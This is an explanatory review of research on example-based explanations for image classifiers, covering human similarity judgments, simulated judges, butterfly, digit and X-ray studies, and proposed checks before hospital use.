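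People sometimes judge that a butterfly looks more like a moth than like another butterfly. Training on such a triplet pulls images from different classes together, which works against the classification loss. Liu and colleagues tried removing these triplets, which made up 15.75% of those for butterflies and moths and 20.69% of those for X-rays. These shares understate how often people went wrong, because people could choose the wrong class only when the two candidates came from different classes. If the candidates were random draws from two equally large classes, that was true of about half the triplets, so people chose the wrong class in roughly 32% of those for insects and 41% of those for X-rays, compared with 50% for guessing. The online workers' judgments of which X-rays look alike therefore carried very little information about pneumonia.

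After filtering, a 50-number representation could predict 70.7% of people's judgements about butterflies and moths, down from 76.2%. Filtering also cannot remove the assumption that similarity is a distance. As *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) explains, the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected that idea in 1977 because people's judgements are asymmetric and depend on context. For example, a doctor might find that a faint patch resembles a textbook one more than the textbook one resembles it, but a distance is the same in both directions.

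### A simulated judge

Before testing people, Liu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated judge, which let them control how well it judged similarity. They used 2,000 computer-drawn insects from two fictional species, which differed in head size and body size but not in tail length or texture. The judge measured similarity as a weighted distance over these four features, and the researchers varied the weights. They rated each judge by its own accuracy when it gave every insect the label of the most similar one.

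The table shows how often the judge chose the correct species with the neutral display, one case from each.

| Judge's own accuracy | Ordinary model's cases | New cases, all triplets | New cases, filtered triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.3% | 60.3% | 75.9% |
| 80% | 89.9% | 80.1% | 90.1% |
| 92% | 89.7% | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |

With filtering, the new cases clearly helped a good judge and made almost no difference to a poor one. Without filtering, poor judges did worse with the new cases than with the ordinary model's cases. Yet even the judge with 50% accuracy found the unfiltered new cases closer than the ordinary ones in 92% of comparisons between cases from the same species, so a researcher who measured only preference would have considered the new cases a success.

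Filtering adds some information about the labels to the triplets, but the improvement came from the judge's sense of similarity. The researchers also trained on triplets in which both candidates belonged to the same species, which contain no information about the labels. For a judge with 92% accuracy, these worked about as well as the filtered triplets (96.0% against 94.9%). Triplets generated from the labels alone, without the judge, gave only 72.3%, well below the ordinary model.

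The persuasive display gave the most worrying result. The judge with 50% accuracy compared only tails and textures, which have nothing to do with the species, but it was right 100% of the time with the new representation and the persuasive display. The display led the judge to the model's answer, which was always right in this simulation. If the model had been wrong, the same method could have led the judge to the wrong answer just as easily.

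### Butterflies, moths and X-rays

The human experiments used 200 photographs of butterflies and moths, 40 of them for testing, and the chest X-rays described earlier. Thirty online workers saw pairs of cases with the same predicted label, one from each representation, and chose the case closer to the new photograph. They chose the new representation's case 53.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 50.1% to 56.2%. For X-rays, 50 workers chose it 51.6% of the time, with an interval of 44.4% to 58.9%, so the preference was not statistically significant. Neither interval accounts for differences between images.

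Other workers then had to classify the images themselves. They saw one case from each class, but not the model's prediction.

| Cases shown | Butterflies and moths | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| New representation, neutral | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Ordinary representation, neutral | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random case from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| New representation, persuasive | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary representation, persuasive | 79.5% | 77.0% |

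With the neutral display, the new cases raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points for insects and 15.3 for X-rays. The ordinary model classified about 97% of the images correctly, but its nearest cases evidently confused people, who did worse with them than with random cases for insects and no better for X-rays.

The results are less informative about whether a hospital should use such a system. The models alone were more accurate than people using any of the neutral displays, so a user who accepted the model's label would have done better. There was no comparison group that worked without cases. Workers were not required to have medical training, though those in the X-ray study got basic instructions and a short quiz. Because the models were almost always right, the experiments also can't show whether the cases help people catch the models' errors.

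For X-rays, it is not clear why the new cases helped. In the paper's results table, the ordinary representation predicts 58.8% of people's triplet judgements, while the new one predicts 60.2% without filtering and 56.1% with it. On those figures, the new representation barely matched people better, if at all. (The paper's text gives 72.2% for the unfiltered version, which would be a real improvement.)

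### Why a slight preference can go with a large gain

The preference test compares two cases with the *same* label, while the classification test compares cases with *different* labels. Suppose we could measure how different two X-rays look to a doctor. With the ordinary model, she sees a pneumonia case at a distance of 4 from the X-ray she is diagnosing and a healthy one at 3, so she wrongly answers "healthy". With the new model, the distances are 3.9 and 8, and she answers correctly. In a preference test, she would compare the pneumonia cases at 3.9 and 4 and choose almost at random.

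We can estimate whether the cases with the correct label could account for the gain alone. Suppose the cases from the other class were equally confusing in both systems. Then accuracy on butterflies and moths could rise by 34.8 points only if the new case with the correct label looked closer than the ordinary one in at least 34.8% of the questions. If the remaining questions split evenly, people would have preferred the new cases about 67% of the time. They did so only 53.2% of the time, so much of the gain probably came from the cases from the other class. The same calculation for X-rays gives 58%, which is just inside the interval, so the two X-ray results may not conflict.

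Liu and colleagues also trained a network only on people's triplets and used it as a stand-in for a human judge of butterflies and moths. The new cases were closer by its measure in 70% of comparisons within the predicted class and 97.5% within the other class. The 70% is near what we would expect from the calculation, but the 97.5% makes the size of the gain more puzzling, because a wrong-class case that looks closer should make the decision harder. Nobody asked people to compare the cases from the other class. That would be an easy experiment, and until someone runs it, the size of the gain remains partly unexplained.

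### Keeping the model and changing the cases

Several researchers have left the model's training alone and asked whether a different choice of cases helps people catch its errors. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this with handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script, on 98 native English speakers. Participants saw 36 digits, half of them misclassified, each with three stored examples of the predicted digit. One group saw the nearest examples according to the network. The other saw examples with the lowest value of

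mismatch of stored image N = Σ ‖M(i) ⊙ (N − P)‖²

P is a typical image of the digit, made by taking the median of each pixel across the training images. Each mask M(i) marks a region that matters to the network's predictions for that digit, and the ⊙ sign means only pixels inside the region count. The new image doesn't appear in the formula, so everything labelled "4" gets the same three examples unless the system first narrows the candidates to images near the new one.

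This is probably why the method helps. If the network mistakes a 6 for a 4, the nearest stored 4s will be odd ones that look like a 6, so the label will seem reasonable. Typical 4s make the mistake easier to see. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants who saw typical examples rated the wrong predictions 2.49 for correctness, compared with 2.83 in the other group. Ratings of correct predictions hardly differed (4.33 and 4.35). Participants who saw typical examples also judged 70% of the predictions correctly, compared with 65% in the other group, and took about 13 seconds per image instead of 16.

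These gains are modest, since a rating of 2.49 is still close to the midpoint. Participants didn't find the explanations more helpful, and their trust and satisfaction didn't change significantly. Ford and Keane see this as a possible advantage, because people got better at judging the system without trusting it more. Similarly, in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), prototypes helped people anticipate a simulated driver's failures but didn't raise their reported confidence. In both studies, measuring satisfaction alone would have missed the benefit. Typical digits help people check the label, but they don't show which stored digits led the network to its answer.

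Highlighting part of each case is another way to change the display. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, drew a box around an area of a photograph that mattered to the prediction and another around the matching area of a stored photograph. They showed 163 people 24 misclassified photographs of everyday things, along with 8 correctly classified ones as attention checks. One group saw boxes on 12 of the misclassified photographs, and the other group saw them on the remaining 12.

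The boxes didn't help people catch errors and, if anything, made some errors look less wrong. The main reported difference is between two halves of the photographs, both shown with boxes, which had average correctness ratings of 1.93 and 1.77. Kenny and colleagues note that people rated the first half higher in general, so the difference may have nothing to do with the boxes. A later analysis compared the same photographs with and without boxes. For four ambiguous ones, the boxes raised the average rating from 2.83 to 3.04. But the researchers chose these four after seeing the ratings and tested for a difference in only one direction, which gave a p-value of 0.036. Testing in both directions would give about 0.07.

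Kenny and colleagues argue that the higher ratings make sense. The network had labelled one photograph of a pie decorated with lemons as "lemon", and the box showed that it was responding to the lemons. Their argument is fair for this photograph, because the viewer learns something true about the network. But this example doesn't show that highlighting helps in general, since a box around a misleading feature might make a serious error look just as reasonable.

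A third option is to include cases that support other labels. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 60 people whether a model had identified birds correctly. Some saw five photographs of the predicted species, and others saw one photograph of each of the five species the model ranked most likely. People who saw the mixed photographs rejected 49.3% of wrong predictions, compared with 22.3% in the other group, but accepted 79.8% of correct predictions, compared with 91.0%.

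Half the predictions in that test were wrong, and people's overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 64.6%. In ordinary use, the model was right 88.6% of the time. If people behaved the same way there, the mixed cases would help them catch 31 more errors per 1,000 predictions but lead them to reject 99 more correct answers. Their overall accuracy would fall from about 83% to 76%. Rejecting about three more correct answers for each extra error caught might be worthwhile in cancer screening but not in sorting holiday photographs.

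The cases in *PCNN* also affected the model's predictions. A separate network scored how similar the new photograph was to the nearest one from each likely species, and the system multiplied the classifier's original confidence in that species by this score. This raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6% without retraining the classifier. The method makes cases part of an existing classifier's decision, but they can't explain how the classifier arrived at its first list of likely species.

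Showing whether the model was right about the stored cases can also help. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people thought aloud while predicting either a person's income bracket or their profession. With each prediction, participants saw the two most similar people from the training data, their true labels, and the model's predictions for them. Participants were about 71% accurate on both tasks, compared with 60% to 61% without AI and 62.5% for the model alone. When they saw the features that mattered marked instead of similar cases, their accuracy was 61% and 64%, and they followed more of the model's wrong predictions.

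The paper's counts suggest that the similar cases helped because participants used them as a record of the model's reliability on similar people. When the model was wrong, participants gave the right answer in 20 of 23 decisions if it had also misclassified both displayed people, but in only 9 of 33 if it had classified both correctly. A doctor could use cases the same way if the screen showed how the model had labelled each stored X-ray. The study was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. No correct prediction happened to come with two misclassified cases, so seeing two was a more dependable warning of an error than it might be elsewhere.

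### What training for approval can cost

A model trained on people's judgements can learn their mistakes. Filtering removes only the judgements that contradict the class labels. If workers group pneumonia X-rays by the patient's build, those triplets are consistent with the labels and stay in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn that judgements based on X-rays from one gender or racial group may not generalize well to other patients. The model can then show cases that look right to the people who trained it but work less well for patients whose X-rays they rarely saw.

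Training can also remove useful signals that people don't recognise. Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, trained ProtoPNet for human approval. Online workers rated matches from 1 to 5, mainly by how much the highlighted area overlapped the bird. The researchers trained a second network on 500 of these ratings to predict the scores. They then moved prototypes towards patches with high predicted ratings, or replaced them with such patches, and retrained the whole model.

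Accuracy dropped sharply before the retraining, from 77.6% to 50.4% in one version. After the retraining, that version reached 79.6%, and five of the six versions ended up more accurate than they started. Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy and interpretability conflict only temporarily, while the model still depends on shortcuts such as the background. The drop doesn't prove that the old prototypes carried valuable signals, since changing the prototypes without adjusting the rest of the network would disrupt almost any model. Some useful signals could still have been lost, even though accuracy recovered. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ProtoPNet can use texture and contrast, which may help prediction but confuse people, and that training on human ratings might penalise such features.

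Their measure of approval is also partly circular, because the network that predicted the ratings had also guided the changes. The average predicted rating rose from 0.47 to 0.60, but nobody asked new people to rate the final prototypes. On a separate measure, the share of the prototypes' response that fell on the bird rose from 73% to 87%, though a prototype can fall entirely on the bird and still respond to something no viewer would guess.

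Muttenthaler, Linhardt, Dippel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, found a similar danger without using prototypes. When they simply transformed a network's representation to match people's judgements, the local arrangement of images changed a great deal and performance on later tasks got worse. Changing the broad arrangement while preserving the local one improved learning from a few examples and the detection of unusual images. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) applies a similar idea to vision foundation models and also reports benefits on such tasks. However, the local arrangement determines which stored image is nearest, so a method that preserves it may improve the model without changing which X-ray is shown as the reference case.

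Even if accuracy does not drop, people may approve of the new cases without learning anything from them. The simulated judge who looked only at tails is an extreme example. A hospital that rewards its developers for doctors' approval may get X-rays that make every label look right, even when the label is wrong.

### Checks after the training

Evaluators should first compare the old and new models' accuracy separately for each hospital and patient group. Overall accuracy can stay the same even if the two models get different patients right. For example, the new model might miss 30 patients that the old one diagnosed correctly, but correctly diagnose 30 that the old one missed. A specialist should check the 30 new misses for a diagnostic sign that the old model used but the judges did not recognise.

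People who supplied no training judgements should then choose among cases for new images. They should include the system's actual users, because training on laypeople's choices may produce X-rays that only laypeople accept. The network trained on people's ratings can't replace these participants. The cases they choose from should include a random one with the same label.

Next, the developers need to check whether the label and the displayed case depend on the same features. They can remove the cloudy patch from a copy of the new X-ray and measure how the model's pneumonia score and its distances to the stored cases change. If the distances change but the score doesn't, the representation may have split into one part that determines the label and another that determines which case is displayed, as in the example with the patient's build. If the model uses the stored cases directly to make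 its prediction, the developers should also run a deletion test.

Finally, doctors should use the system on a set of predictions that includes many errors. Some doctors should see the new cases, some the old ones, some random ones and some none. The hospital should record how many wrong predictions each group rejects and how many correct ones it accepts, then recalculate the results for the error rate it expects in practice. Before seeing the results, it should decide how many false alarms it would tolerate for each extra error caught, because afterwards it will be tempting to choose a number that favours the new system.
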